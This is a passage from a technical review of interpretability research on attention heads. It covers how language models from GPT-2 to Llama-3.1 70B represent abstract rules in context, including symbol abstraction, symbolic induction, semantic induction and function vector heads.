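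Attention weights do not reveal whether a head carries a role or a token from the place it attends to. For this, the researchers compared the heads' outputs across prompts. From each of 40 sets of tokens they built four prompts, so that the same token sometimes had role A and sometimes role B. If a head represents roles, its outputs should be alike whenever the role is the same. If it represents tokens, they should be alike whenever the token is the same. The researchers measured how strongly the observed similarities correlated with each prediction. They did the same for queries, keys and values:

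| Part of the head | Prediction | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Roles | 0.30 | – | 0.57 |
| Queries | Tokens | 0.41 | – | 0.06 |
| Keys | Roles | 0.62 | – | 0.50 |
| Keys | Tokens | 0.22 | – | 0.23 |
| Values | Roles | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Values | Tokens | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Outputs | Roles | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Outputs | Tokens | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

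The heads' outputs fit the three-stage account. The outputs of symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads resemble the pattern for roles more than the pattern for tokens, while those of retrieval heads are closer to the pattern for tokens. Within retrieval heads, the query represents a role and the value represents a token, which also fits the account.

The keys of the symbol abstraction heads fit the original proposal less well. In that proposal, these heads find matches by comparing tokens, so their queries and keys should both mainly represent tokens. But the keys resemble roles (0.62) much more than tokens (0.22), and Yang and colleagues describe them as a mixture. The keys must contain some token information, or the heads could not tell which items match, but the heads evidently don't compare tokens alone.

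Symbolic induction heads needed a separate test because two explanations of their queries and keys make the same predictions for ABA and ABB. The keys might encode the role of the preceding item, as in token induction but with roles in place of tokens, or the queries and keys might encode position within an example, so that the position to be filled matches the same position in earlier examples. Yang and colleagues distinguished the two with the four-item rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. Position within the example correlated with the queries at 0.63 and the keys at 0.73, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for the preceding role. The heads therefore seem to look up which role filled the same position in earlier examples, which makes them less like token induction heads than their name suggests.

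### Traces of the tokens

The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads have a correlation of 0.24 with the token pattern, which indicates that they carry some information about token identity. The outputs of symbolic induction heads also show faint traces of it. A head could still represent the role in the same way for every token in some of its output dimensions while carrying token information in others.

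Yang and colleagues tested for this with a linear decoder, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a head's output. They trained it to tell role A from role B on 200 prompts for each rule and tested it on another 200 with entirely different tokens. It was correct 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads, compared with 50% for guessing. The heads' outputs therefore encode the role in a way that carries over to new tokens. A decoder cannot show that later layers use this encoding, but the patching results make it likely that they use the role in some form.

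Role information was also weaker when the model gave a wrong answer. The correlation between the outputs and the role pattern fell from 0.63 to 0.49 for symbolic induction heads and from 0.52 to 0.47 for symbol abstraction heads. Both drops are statistically significant, but the small drop for symbol abstraction heads suggests that the model makes many errors even when these heads have represented the examples quite well.

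Wessel measured how much of the effect of symbolic induction heads in smaller models remains when the tokens change. She took the outputs of these heads from prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with one. In Llama-3.1-8B on the ABA rule, accuracy rose from about 60% to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared any tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, patches from prompts with different tokens produced only 69% of the improvement produced by patches from matching prompts, and in Qwen3-4B only 52%. The heads in the two smaller models therefore seem to mix the role with more information about particular tokens. Because each model comes from a different family, the difference may reflect training or design as much as size.

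### Removing heads, and the comparison with token induction

Yang and colleagues next tested whether Llama-3.1 70B needs these heads to complete the patterns. They used 40 new prompts and ablated the heads of each type cumulatively, from the highest causal mediation score to the lowest. For comparison, they replaced each ablated head with the lowest-scoring head in the same layer. As a second control, they ablated random heads, repeating this ten times.

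For all three types, the probability of the correct answer fell rapidly toward zero as the researchers removed the high-scoring heads. In the controls, it fell that far only after they had removed almost every head in the model. The random control is the fairer one because some of the lowest-scoring heads have negative scores, and removing a head that works against the rule might help the model. The result shows that the model depends on the high-scoring heads for this task, but these heads may also have other functions, since the researchers did not report how the same ablations affected the model's performance on ordinary text.

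Yang and colleagues tested whether symbolic induction heads were the same as token induction heads, since Olsson and colleagues had proposed that some token induction heads also perform a looser, more abstract kind of matching. They computed the prefix-matching score of every head in Llama-3.1 70B on repeated sequences of 50 random tokens, and found a correlation of only 0.11 with the symbolic induction score. They conclude that different heads perform the two kinds of induction. This is well supported as a general tendency, but a few of the 5,120 heads could still do both, like the ones Olsson and colleagues described. Symbolic induction heads overlap much more with function vector heads.

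### Letter strings and word pairs

Identity rules are a narrow test of abstraction because the answer is always a token copied from the prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the causal analysis in Llama-3.1 70B on two other kinds of problem, again with two complete examples in each prompt.

In the letter-string problems, one rule replaces the last of three letters with its successor in the alphabet, so [i j k] becomes [i j l]. The other rule replaces the first letter with its predecessor, so [j k l] becomes [i k l]. The two results begin and end with the same letters, so the researchers could again change the rule without changing the tokens at the patched positions. The model completed 99.2% of the successor problems and 82.0% of the predecessor problems.

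The same order of early, intermediate and late heads appeared, but retrieval alone was not enough, because the new letter need not appear in the prompt. Patching the MLPs had most of its effect after the layers where retrieval heads first appear. Yang and colleagues infer that the model first retrieves the corresponding letter and that the MLPs then move it one place forward or back.

Each word problem required a synonym or an antonym. For example, "idle" completes both "lazy :" after examples of synonyms and "energetic :" after examples of antonyms. The researchers built the problems from 46 sets of words, which they generated with GPT-4 and checked by hand. They counted an answer as correct if the model ranked it above the word the other relation would give, so guessing would score 50%. Llama-3.1 70B scored 77.0% on synonyms and 88.4% on antonyms.

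All three types of head appeared in these problems too, in the expected order. They were not always the same heads, even within one task. Yang and colleagues correlated each head's score under one rule with its score under the other:

| Head type | ABA and ABB | Successor and predecessor | Synonym and antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
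| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The correlation of −0.63 means that symbolic induction heads that scored high for synonyms tended to score low or negative for antonyms. Yang and colleagues interpret the weak and negative correlations as a sign that heads specialize in particular tasks and relations.

The design of the word problems may also contribute to the negative correlation, because "lazy" and "energetic" have opposite meanings. A head that only passed on the meaning of the query word would favor "idle" when patched from the "lazy" prompt and "active" when patched from the "energetic" prompt. Since "active" is the expected answer in both tests, the head would score negatively in the first and positively in the second. In the identity rule task, averaging over the two directions removes most of this kind of effect. The researchers reported the directions separately for synonyms and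 antonyms, so some high-scoring heads may carry only the meaning of a word, not a relation.

Correlations between head scores on different tasks were mostly low. For symbol abstraction heads, they were 0.20 between identity rules and letter strings, and 0.08 between word problems and each of the other two tasks. Symbolic induction heads were more consistent, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.42. Retrieval heads' scores on word problems were almost unrelated to their scores on the other two tasks.

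Wessel found a similar division in Gemma-2-2B. The same symbolic induction head and the same retrieval head scored highest on both identity rules and letter strings, regardless of the number of examples, but the top-scoring symbol abstraction heads differed between the two tasks. A search that uses only identity rules could therefore miss symbol abstraction heads that a small model uses for other patterns.

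## Thirteen models compared, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 72B

To find out how common the three kinds of head are, Yang and colleagues ran the identity rule task and the patching tests on twelve models besides Llama-3.1 70B. The thirteen models range from 124 million to 72 billion parameters and belong to four families: OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), Google's Gemma-2 (2024), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (2024) and Meta's Llama-3.1 (2024). All the models below two billion parameters are versions of GPT-2, so the evidence about models that small comes from one family.

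The comparison uses prompts with ten complete examples, whereas the main analysis of Llama-3.1 70B used two. Small models need the extra examples. Wessel found that Gemma-2-2B completed 17% of ABA prompts correctly after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. Yang and colleagues measured each model's accuracy with one to ten examples on 500 prompts for each rule.

With ten examples, the nine models from the newer families performed the task almost perfectly. All nine had significant heads of all three types, in the expected order from early to late layers. The GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. Gemma-2-2B is therefore the smallest pretrained model in the study with all three types of head.

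For the twelve added models, the paper reports only accuracy and patching results. The attention patterns, comparisons of head outputs and ablations come from Llama-3.1 70B. So a "symbol abstraction head" in Gemma-2-2B is a head that passed the patching test. Yang and colleagues did not separately check what it attends to.

### The strongest heads in each model

The paper shows the scores as heatmaps, with one colored cell for each significant head. The table gives the top of each heatmap's color scale, which should be close to the strongest head's score but is not a maximum that Yang and colleagues report. A zero means that no head passed the significance test, though some heads may still have had an effect.

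| Model | Attention heads | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 144 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium (335M) | 384 | 0.15 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 720 | 0.04 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,200 | 0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 208 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 672 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 1,472 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 |
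| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,920 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,560 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Wessel scored the heads of two of these models on her own prompts and printed the numbers, so her results can be used to check these readings. With ten examples, her strongest heads in Gemma-2-2B score 2.07 for symbol abstraction, 9.02 for symbolic induction and 6.73 for retrieval. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding scores are 1.30, 6.39 and 7.47. The table's six readings for these two models are all within 25% of her scores.

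The scores do not rise with model size, and in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 they mostly fall. The strongest symbolic induction head scores 8.4 in Gemma-2-2B but only 1.2 in Llama-3.1 70B. The Gemma head multiplies the odds of the expected answer by more than 4,000, which could reverse the model's answer on many prompts, while the Llama head multiplies them by about three. One likely reason is that a large model spreads the same work over more heads, since Llama-3.1 70B has about 25 times as many as Gemma-2-2B. Logit scales may also differ between model families. A high score therefore shows that one head has a large effect in that model, but it doesn't show that the model is better at abstraction.

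Comparing two head types within one model avoids the problem of scale. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest symbol abstraction head scores about a fifth as high as the strongest symbolic induction head. The lowest ratio in the newer families is 8%, in Gemma-2 27B. The ratio is about 3% in GPT-2 Medium and about 1% in GPT-2 Large, so GPT-2's abstraction heads are unusually weak even after allowing for scale.

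### The split result in GPT-2

All four GPT-2 models have significant symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads, and the strongest of these heads score higher than their counterparts in Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Only the heads for the first stage, symbol abstraction, are nearly absent. Yang and colleagues write in their conference slides for the paper that these heads "rarely emerged" in GPT-2.

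The paper also gives GPT-2's abstraction scores separately for each rule, again as heatmaps:

| Model | ABA | ABB | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.24 | 0 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

In each size, very few heads passed the test for ABA and none passed for ABB. Even the significant effects are small. A score of 0.10 corresponds to an increase of about 11% in the odds of the expected answer, and a score of 0.24 to an increase of about 27%. The strongest abstraction head in Gemma-2-2B multiplies the odds by about five.

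Averaging scores across the two rules removes the heads in GPT-2 Small and XL from the main results. A head that scores 0.10 for ABA and 0 for ABB averages 0.05, which may fall below the significance threshold. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that GPT-2 Small has no heads that respond to this test, but at least one responds for ABA.

However, a shift for only one rule is weaker evidence than shifts for both. The expected shift is toward the second item of the unfinished line for ABA and toward the first for ABB. A head should produce both shifts if it represents both roles and the later heads use its output. GPT-2's few abstraction heads produce a detectable shift in only one direction.

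The split is also hard to reconcile with the three-stage account, in which symbolic induction heads read the roles that symbol abstraction heads have already attached to the third items. GPT-2's symbolic induction heads must get information about the rule from another source, or from abstraction heads too weak to pass the test. Attention patterns might have shown which tokens these heads attend to, but Yang and colleagues published none for GPT-2.

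The models that Li and Webb trained from scratch show the reverse pattern, although they have GPT-2 Small's dimensions.

The choice of tokens in the prompts may also affect the GPT-2 results. The main text of the paper describes sampling tokens from each model's own vocabulary, but the appendix describes sampling English tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary. GPT-2 splits text differently, so some of Llama's tokens would become two or more tokens in GPT-2. The third item of an example would then no longer be a single token at a fixed position, and a patch at the expected position could miss it. Wessel used the vocabulary that Yang and colleagues released with their code, but kept only entries that were single tokens in the model she was testing and didn't merge with the caret. The paper doesn't mention a similar check for GPT-2.

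### What the comparison says about scale

Yang and colleagues suggest, based on the thirteen models, that these mechanisms "may only emerge at certain scales", where scale could mean model size or the amount of training data. The distinction matters because the GPT-2 models are smaller and older than almost all of the others, and they were trained on much less text.

The GPT-2 models lack robust abstraction heads at every size tested, including 1.5 billion parameters, while the newer models have all three types of head at every size tested, including two billion. No family gains or loses the full set as its size changes, so the comparison does not locate a minimum size, if one exists. Any difference between the families could explain the contrast between GPT-2 and the newer models. The four GPT-2 models also share a design and a training set, so they are closer to one negative case than to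 four independent ones.

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads, while Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and 208 heads, so a shortage of layers or heads is unlikely to explain why GPT-2 XL lacks the full set. Its heads are smaller than Gemma's, though, and the study did not test whether head size matters.

Yang and colleagues tested no model from a recent family below two billion parameters. Neither Gemma-2 nor Llama-3.1 includes a model that small, since their smallest versions have two billion and eight billion parameters. Qwen2.5 also comes in versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but they tested it only from seven billion up. The 1.5-billion-parameter version would have been especially useful to test, because it is about the size of GPT-2 XL and the larger models in its family have the full set of heads.

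They treat the results as further evidence that these heads support abstract reasoning, because every model that did well on the task had all three types, while the GPT-2 models did not do well and lacked robust abstraction heads. The link holds across the thirteen models, but a model with low accuracy can still have the heads. Wessel found all three types in Gemma-2-2B with one example in the prompt, when its accuracy on ABA was 17%.

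### A replication in three models

As of October 2026, Wessel's study appears to be the only published direct replication of the three head types by another researcher. She is an independent researcher, but her method is not fully independent because she used the same scoring procedure and significance test. She found all three head types in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which were in the original comparison, and in Qwen3-4B, which was not. The result for Gemma-2-2B therefore does not depend on one group's prompts or code, and Qwen3-4B fills part of the gap between two and seven billion parameters.

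Wessel scored the heads with one, two, four and ten examples in the prompt. The table shows the score of the strongest head in each case:

| Model | Head type | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Symbol abstraction | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.73 | 2.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Symbolic induction | 1.40 | 2.73 | 5.78 | 9.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Retrieval | 0.82 | 2.48 | 3.94 | 6.73 |
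| Qwen3-4B | Symbol abstraction | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | Symbolic induction | 2.20 | 3.51 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | Retrieval | 2.09 | 2.71 | 3.26 | 3.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Symbol abstraction | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Symbolic induction | 1.81 | 2.55 | 4.60 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval | 2.58 | 3.75 | 5.42 | 7.47 |

In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, scores for all three types rise with more examples. But in Qwen3-4B, the strongest symbolic induction head scores highest with two examples and loses more than half of that score by ten. Wessel notes that the effect seems to spread over more heads. A search that tests heads only with ten examples could therefore underestimate individual heads in some models.

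The same heads tend to rank highest whatever the number of examples, which makes it less likely that they passed by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, three symbol abstraction heads, four symbolic induction heads and three retrieval heads stayed in the top five for their type at all four lengths. Two random sets of five heads from that model would share 0.12 heads on average. The top five in Qwen3-4B were less stable. Only one symbol abstraction head and one symbolic induction head stayed in the top five at every length.

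Gemma-2-2B also had all three types of head on letter strings. With two examples, it completed 89% of problems that used the successor rule but only 17.6% of those that used the predecessor rule, and just four pairs of predecessor prompts passed the filter for correct answers. With ten examples, its accuracy on predecessor problems rose to 76.4%, which left enough prompts for a proper test.

### Whether the heads in Gemma-2-2B do their jobs

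Wessel's patches from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one also tested whether the heads could improve a model's answers. She patched each type of head separately and then all three together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 200 ABA prompts:

| Patched heads | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 27.0 | 59.5 |
| Random other heads | 9.0 | 30.0 | 66.5 |
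| Symbol abstraction only | 19.5 | 57.0 | 82.0 |
| Symbolic induction only | 70.5 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| Retrieval only | 67.0 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| All three types | 87.5 | 95.5 | 94.5 |

Patching all three types of heads brought Gemma-2-2B most of the way to the 99% accuracy it reaches with ten examples of its own. Patching its symbol abstraction heads alone added only six correct answers out of 200 for ABA and one for ABB. In Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same patch raised accuracy by 17 to 30 percentage points.

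This result is a weak point in the evidence for Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model with the full set, because symbol abstraction heads are the type that GPT-2 seems to lack. It doesn't contradict the significant scores of Gemma's abstraction heads, because the two tests differ. The scoring test with ten examples inserts the opposite role at ten positions and measures a change in logits, while this experiment strengthens the correct role at one position and counts answers. A role may have to appear in several examples before Gemma-2-2B's symbolic induction heads act on it. Still, the main evidence that the model's abstraction heads matter for its answers is the patching score.

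The evidence for the later stages is stronger. Wessel gave Gemma-2-2B an unfinished line, such as "ks ^ ixe ^", with no examples to show the rule. The model gave the ABA answer ("ks" for this line) 1% of the time and the ABB answer ("ixe") 8% of the time. She then patched in the outputs of seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads from a prompt that had ten examples before the same line. The model gave the ABA answer in 56% of cases when the examples followed ABA, and the ABB answer in 73% when they followed ABB. Patching the retrieval heads alone produced the ABA answer in only 18% of cases, so those heads were not simply carrying over a finished answer.

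Another experiment tested whether Gemma-2-2B needs its retrieval heads. Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 significant heads over prompts with ten examples, summed them into one vector for each rule, and inserted an amplified copy into prompts without examples. This raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. Ablating the nine retrieval heads reduced it to 13%. Ablating the seven symbolic induction heads reduced it only to 65%, presumably because the inserted vector already supplied much of what those heads would have computed.

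### Smaller models that nobody appears to have tested

Nobody appears to have published tests of the three head types in Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, the small Gemma 3 models or Pythia. Yang and colleagues promised to release their code, and Wessel has released hers. She ran the Gemma-2-2B experiments on a laptop with 36 GB of memory, so computing power should not prevent tests of smaller models.

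*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a related ability at these sizes, in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ablating token induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. The largest model also did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little or no effect. Token induction heads therefore explain nearly all of the smaller models' performance on those sequences. These heads cannot solve the identity rule task, so the result does not show whether the same models have symbol abstraction heads.

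*Illusion or Algorithm?* uses the whole Pythia family, including checkpoints saved during training, to investigate whether in-context learning is memorization or a symbolic algorithm. It uses different tasks and a different method, so its results cannot substitute for causal mediation scores on the identity rule task. Running that task on Pythia would fill much of the gap, since the family includes models smaller and larger than GPT-2 XL, all trained on the same text.

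## Semantic induction heads and function vector heads in small pretrained models

Researchers have rarely tested models below two billion parameters for concept induction heads or symbol abstraction heads. They have more often searched small models for two other kinds of head that do more than copy single tokens. Semantic induction heads attend to a word and make related words more likely in the output. Function vector heads carry a summary of the task shown in a prompt's examples. These heads have been found in models with little more than a hundred million parameters, but whether they count as symbolic heads depends on what the test for each kind requires.

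### Semantic induction heads in InternLM2-1.8B

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, searched for semantic induction heads in InternLM2-1.8B, an open model with 24 layers of 16 heads. They tested it on 1,000 paragraphs, each with a list of the relations between the things it mentions. In a text about a nice pen for writing, for example, "nice" modifies "pen" and a pen is used for writing. A head that attends to "pen" and promotes "nice" or "writing" would be a semantic induction head.

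The researchers tested three grammatical relations (subject and predicate, predicate and object, modifier and modified word) and seven semantic relations: part of, compared with, used for, feature of, kind of, used to evaluate, and joined with. Each relation links a source word to a related word, such as "pen" to "writing".

For every later position in the text, they first check whether a head attends mainly to the source word, with at least 2.2 times the attention it gives to any other word. If it does, they convert the output of the head's value and output matrices into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. They then compare the tokens that have already appeared in the text:

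$$q_k = \max(0,\ p_k - \bar{p}), \qquad a = \frac{q_{\text{related}}}{\sum_k q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of earlier token $k$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all earlier tokens. The ratio $a$ is the related word's excess over $\bar{p}$ divided by the total excess of all earlier tokens above $\bar{p}$. The head's relation index is the average of $a$ over positions and word pairs. For example, if a head raises three earlier tokens above the average by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the related word is the second, then $a = 0.03/0.10 = 0.3$.

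The best heads scored about 0.3 for subjects and objects and somewhat less for modifiers. When Ren and colleagues replaced the related word with the tenth word of the text, every head scored below 0.1. About ten heads stood out for objects, and 5 to 15 stood out for each semantic relation.

The index measures a share, so a head can score high while barely changing any probability. The comparison with the tenth word also does not account for the tendency of related words to be close together. A head that promotes whatever is near the word it attends to could therefore score well in both directions of a relation. Some heads did, which Ren and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model understands relations as reciprocal.

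The evidence that these heads matter to the model comes from when they appear during training. Ren and colleagues trained a second model of roughly a billion parameters from scratch and measured its heads every 200 steps. The model began to copy the format of examples after about 1.6 billion tokens and to find the pattern in them after about 4 billion, which is around when many semantic induction heads appeared. But Olsson and colleagues found that token induction heads form at about the same stage of training, so the timing cannot show which kind of head was responsible, though an ablation could have.

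The 1.8-billion-parameter size again reflects which models Ren and colleagues chose to test. They say limited computing resources kept them to models of about a billion parameters, and they tested no smaller ones.

### Promoting a related word and copying a meaning

The test for concept induction heads is stricter than the relation index. A head scores well for concept copying only if its output contains information about more than the next token. The relation index measures one related token at a time, so a head could score well on it by promoting "writing" whenever it attends to "pen", using an association stored in its weights, without representing a whole word or copying anything from the text.

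For semantic relations, Ren and colleagues replaced each entity named in the paragraphs with a single capital letter, because many of the entities are several tokens long. This makes the test harder in one respect, since the letter "B" means nothing by itself and a model can tell only from the rest of the sentence that B is used for C. The replacement also removes what the concept copying score measures, because a single letter has no second token and no word meaning to copy. Ren and colleagues list the restriction to pairs of single tokens among the limitations of their method.

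The two kinds of head also promote different words. The concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues describe reproduce the word they attend to, possibly in another language, while a semantic induction head that attends to "pen" promotes a different word. A perfect concept induction head could therefore score zero on the relation index. So the semantic induction heads in InternLM2-1.8B are not evidence of concept induction heads at 1.8 billion parameters, although the model may contain both.

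The case for counting them as symbolic heads is no stronger. A head that tracked abstract relations such as "subject of" and "used for" regardless of the words involved would resemble a symbol abstraction head. But the relation index averages over whatever pairs occur in the paragraphs, so it cannot distinguish a head that represents a relation from one that has learned many individual associations. Telling them apart would require prompts in which the same words swap roles, like the ABA and ABB prompts of Yang and colleagues.

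### Function vectors and their score

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues found function vector heads by studying tasks rather than relations between words. They gave models examples of a task, such as words followed by their antonyms, and found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of it. They called the sum of those heads' outputs a function vector. Adding the antonym vector to a prompt that contains only "fast:" can make a model answer "slow" without any examples. The vectors had their strongest effects in the middle layers. They often contained information about which answers are possible, such as a list of countries, but this information alone was not enough to reconstruct a working vector.

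To score individual heads, researchers use a form of activation patching. They record a head's average output at the end of prompts with correct examples. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be followed by "small", and run the model again with the head's output replaced by the recorded average. The function vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

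$$S(h) = P_{\text{patched}}(y) - P_{\text{shuffled}}(y)$$

The shuffled prompt no longer shows the task, so a head that restores the answer must supply some information about the task. The score does not indicate what form that information takes. The score also depends on the answer's starting probability, as the concept copying score does.

### Results from 70 million to seven billion parameters

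In the broadest search, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested twelve models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7b. They classified the top 2% of heads by function vector score as function vector heads, and the top 2% by token induction score as token induction heads.

Function vector heads are defined as the top 2% of a model's heads by score, so every model has them, even if none of its heads has much effect. The top 2% is about three heads in GPT-2 Small and about one in Pythia-70M. Evidence that these heads have any effect must come from the size of their scores and from interventions.

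Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model and measured the model's accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Removing function vector heads generally lowered accuracy more than removing token induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. In Pythia-70M, the two ablations had similar effects.

Some heads score high on both measures, which complicates the comparison. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and 5 to 15% of their heads in the others, but the function vector heads in most models still ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for token induction. The researchers therefore repeated the ablations, sparing any head in the top 2% on the other measure. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining token induction heads hurt accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing the remaining function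 vector heads still hurt it considerably.

The results depended on the measure. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares a model's errors on early and late tokens, ablating token induction heads had more effect than ablating function vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as model size increased. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than ablating random heads.

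The function vector scores showed no clear trend with model size. They were very low in Pythia-70M, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model may be too small for function vector heads to emerge. But scores were also low in Llama-2-7b, which is a hundred times larger, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is too small. The highest individual scores came from Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, whose heads are unusually large for models of their size. Each head in Pythia-1B has 256 dimensions, compared with 64 in every GPT-2 model.

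In another test, Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to prompts with shuffled answers. This restored most of the accuracy that the models reached with correct examples. The only exception they name is Pythia-2.8B. Pythia-70M's weak scores therefore do not establish that it lacks function vectors, though it has less accuracy to restore than a larger model does.

Other papers also report function vector heads in small models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) builds function vectors from the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and compares two ways of choosing the heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained models with 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. Some were ordinary models, some gained depth during training by duplicating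 layers, and some applied the same block of layers twice. In all three designs at the largest size, removing function vector heads lowered accuracy on tasks with examples more than removing token induction heads did. The designs' relative dependence on function vector heads varied with model size, but each model was trained only once, so some of that variation may be chance.

Function vectors work better in some model families than in others, even at larger sizes. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracts them from Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with at least four billion parameters. Adding them to prompts without examples did not make the Gemma 3 models perform the task, even at 27 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

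### Function vector heads that begin as token induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt used saved checkpoints of the Pythia models to follow individual heads through training. Strong token induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps (roughly 2 billion tokens), and function vector heads after about 16,000 (roughly 34 billion tokens). Many of the heads that became function vector heads first had high token induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

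Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Token induction may be an early stage that a head passes through before it learns something more useful. Alternatively, these heads may perform token induction and other functions at once, which spreads out their attention and lowers their measured token induction score. They consider the second harder to reconcile with the ablations, because removing function vector heads with low token induction scores still reduces accuracy. However, some function vector heads never had high token induction scores, so the early stage is not necessary for every head.

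They suggested suppressing token induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still form. The HAPAX models of Sahin and colleagues come close to this experiment. Their training gave little reward for copying, but they still developed function vector heads.

Kapl and colleagues also found that function vector heads emerge later than token induction heads. In the three-billion-parameter model that grew by duplicating layers, six of the twelve strongest function vector heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer model. Counting function vector heads can therefore overstate how many times a model has learned a function independently.

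*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) showed that a head can score high for token induction without the model relying on it. Sabry and Belz trained models with 130 million to one billion parameters and added short repeated sequences to the training text of some. The additions raised token induction scores but did not reliably improve performance on tasks with examples in the prompt. Ablating the top token induction heads did the most relative damage in the models trained only on natural text. Some of the ablated heads may also have been function vector heads, so this result does not necessarily conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's.

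### From function vectors to symbolic induction

A finding by Yang and colleagues seems to connect function vector heads in small models to symbolic heads. In Llama-3.1 70B, they found a correlation of 0.86 between each head's function vector score, computed at the last position of the prompt, and its symbolic induction score. They conclude that the two are "essentially the same set of attention heads". Both kinds are in the intermediate layers and attend mainly to the last item of each example.

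If function vector heads are symbolic induction heads, then small models with function vector heads also have symbolic induction heads. The claim that small models have function vector heads is reasonably secure for models with more than about a hundred million parameters, but the claim that these heads are symbolic induction heads is much less secure.

The correlation was measured in one 70-billion-parameter model on identity rules, which makes a high value easier to obtain. Both scores are computed by patching a head's output at the last position and measuring how far the answer moves toward the one the examples imply. On the same task, any head that carries the rule should therefore score well on both, whatever form the rule takes. A few heads can also produce a high correlation when almost all the others score near zero, which is usually the case for function vector scores.

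Yin and Steinhardt scored their heads on tasks such as translation and antonyms, not on identity rules. Even within Llama-3.1 70B, a head's symbolic induction score on one kind of task only loosely predicted its score on another. A head that represents the antonym task in Pythia-410M might not help the model complete ABA patterns.

A head could also summarize a task without representing a sequence of roles. "Translate into French" describes what to do with a word, but it doesn't divide the prompt into A items and B items. A strong function vector head would therefore be a good candidate for a symbolic induction head, but it would still have to pass the test with changed rules and changed tokens.

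### How abstract function vectors are

Several experiments have tested whether a function vector represents a task the same way when the prompt looks different. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) gave Llama-3.1 8B and 70B the same tasks as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. The function vectors for antonyms were similar in English and French but very different for multiple choice. Multiple-choice prompts produced similar vectors even when one asked for an antonym and another for a category. The heads that produced the vectors responded most strongly to whether the answer was in the prompt or had to be generated.

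The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same task, regardless of format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector, which is unrelated to the concept copying score. Concept vectors for antonyms and categories changed much less with format than function vectors did.
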